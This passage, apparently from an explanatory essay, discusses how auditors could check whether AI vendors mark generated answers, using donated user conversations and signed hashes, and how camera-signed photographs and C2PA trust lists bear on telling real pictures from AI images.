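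Auditors could also recruit people who already use the product. These users have normal payment histories and ask varied questions, so the vendor would struggle to identify them. Better still, they could donate answers from the previous month. The vendor would have decided whether to mark those answers before it knew about the audit, and changing its settings later could not alter the copies users had kept.

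Donors would need to remove personal information, and might choose only harmless conversations. This would protect their privacy but make the sample less representative, because recipes are easier to share than business documents. Some donors might edit the answers or submit their own writing, perhaps to embarrass a vendor. If 5% of the donations were human text, a fully compliant vendor with a 95% detection rate would score about 90%. To prevent this, the vendor could sign a hash of every answer on delivery. A valid signature would show that a donated answer came from the vendor, so the vendor couldn't blame the donor for a missing mark.

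### Signing real photographs

Signing photographs in the camera doesn't depend on AI vendors. If genuine photographs carry proof of their origin, an AI vendor can't make its pictures look like signed photographs by leaving them unmarked.

This works only if most real photographs are signed. Suppose a feed has 70 real photographs and 30 AI pictures, and cameras have signed 90% of the real ones and none of the AI pictures. That leaves 7 real photographs and 30 AI pictures unsigned, so a viewer can be about 81% sure that AI made any given unsigned picture. If cameras have signed only 1% of the real photographs, the figure is 30%, the same as for any picture in the feed. Today's feeds are much closer to the second case, and platforms that strip signatures keep them there.

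Camera makers have more reason than AI vendors to keep provenance marks, because customers who want proof will pay for a camera that signs its pictures. But Apple and Google sell both phones and AI tools, and their editing programs can change a picture after the camera has signed it. The system also depends on who may sign, which C2PA's trust lists only partly control. Photographs taken before signing began will never have this proof, and people who photograph police violence or corporate wrongdoing may have good reasons to leave the signature out, so a viewer who distrusted every unsigned picture would distrust these too.

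No device can verify that a person composed a text in the way a camera can verify that it took a photo. A word processor could record that a person typed an essay over three hours, but the person might have been copying it from a chatbot on another screen.
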